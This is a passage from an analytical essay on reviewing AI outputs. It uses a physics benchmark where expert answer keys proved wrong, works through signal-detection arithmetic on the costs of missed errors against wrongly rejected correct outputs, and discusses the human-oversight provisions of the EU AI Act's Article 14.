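Checking an output against a known answer works only if that answer is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists in each area supplied the problems and solutions. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several problems. The researchers looked more closely, consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers matched in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

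The researchers wrongly rejected these answers because they compared them with expert solutions, as any careful reviewer would, and the expert solutions were wrong. Suspicion of AI was not the cause. Someone found the mistakes by rechecking the cases where the model and the experts disagreed. A reviewer with less time, or with a stronger expectation that the AI would fail, might not have rechecked them.

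As a model becomes more accurate, its disagreements with a reviewer are more often due to the reviewer's mistakes. If a model gets 2% of problems wrong and the reference solutions get 6% wrong, then when only one of them is right, it is the model about three quarters of the time. Warning the reviewer that the model makes mistakes would be accurate, but it would encourage them to suspect the model when the reference solution is more likely to be wrong.

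### When extra suspicion is worth the cost

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are bad, and a warning affects the people reviewing them as it did the hypothetical viewers in the first section. The reviewers' d′ stays at 1, while their hit rate rises from 26% to 50% and their false-positive rate from 5% to 16%.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs caught | 5 | 10 |
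| Good outputs rejected | 49 | 157 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 10% | 6% |

The warning catches about 5 more bad outputs and rejects about 108 more good ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if missing a bad output costs more than about 22 times as much as rejecting a good one. In general, if *b* is the share of outputs that are bad, a rise in suspicion pays off when

cost of a miss / cost of a false rejection > (1 − *b*) × rise in *F* / (*b* × rise in *H*)

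The result depends heavily on the share of outputs that are bad. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were bad, the same warning would be worthwhile as long as a miss was at least about twice as harmful as a false rejection. If only two were bad, a miss would have to be about 230 times as harmful. A warning that is useful on an unreliable system could therefore do more harm than good on a very accurate one.

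The same reasoning gives the best threshold. A reviewer should reject an output when the odds that it is bad exceed the cost of a false rejection divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 20 times as much, for example, that means rejecting anything with odds of being bad above 1 to 20. Adding the two costs to the earlier formula for the best threshold gives

c = ln[(1 − *b*) × cost of a false rejection / (*b* × cost of a miss)] / d′

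Peh, Dodgson and colleagues also work out the best threshold from the base rate and how bad a miss and a false rejection each are, as part of a method for testing how well people work with AI (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). In the example, the reviewers' original threshold would be best if a miss were about 16 times as bad as a false rejection, and their threshold after the warning would be best if a miss were about 30 times as bad.

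How much a false rejection matters depends on what happens next. If each one leads to a ten-minute second check, the 108 extra rejections take 18 hours of work to catch five mistakes. That could be reasonable for a drug dosage but absurd for a product description. But if a doctor replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the false rejection may harm the patient as much as a missed mistake would, in which case the warning would do far more harm than good.

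Poor reviewers can contribute little when misses are much worse than false rejections. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the formula implies that reviewers with a d′ of 1 should reject 58% of the good outputs to catch 18 of the 20 bad ones. Better checking is much more useful than more suspicion. Reviewers with a d′ of 2 who rejected only 5% of good outputs would catch 13 bad ones, more than the warned reviewers caught while rejecting three times as many good outputs. Access to sources, time to use them and a list of the system's usual mistakes might all raise d′, though all of them require resources.

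Reviewers respond to the consequences of their decisions when those consequences fall on them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), rewarding people for accuracy made them rely on AI less and override it more. An organisation that reprimands reviewers for every mistake they pass, but never counts the good outputs they reject, can unintentionally encourage them to reject too much because that is their safest course.

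### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

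Article 14 addresses automation bias but does not mention the opposite tendency, to reject correct output. This emphasis is understandable, given how readily people followed wrong advice in the experiments on medical images. The article does not encourage wrongful rejection either, since its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and overriding a correct output can endanger all of these. Still, a company could meet the requirement on automation bias with a general warning and never measure how many correct outputs its reviewers reject.

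The article goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If each checker caught half of the false matches and rejected 16% of the true ones, two checkers working independently would stop 75% of the false matches and 29% of the true ones. Adding the second checker mostly has the same effect as lowering the threshold for rejecting a match. That makes sense if acting against the wrong person does much more harm than failing to act on a correct match.
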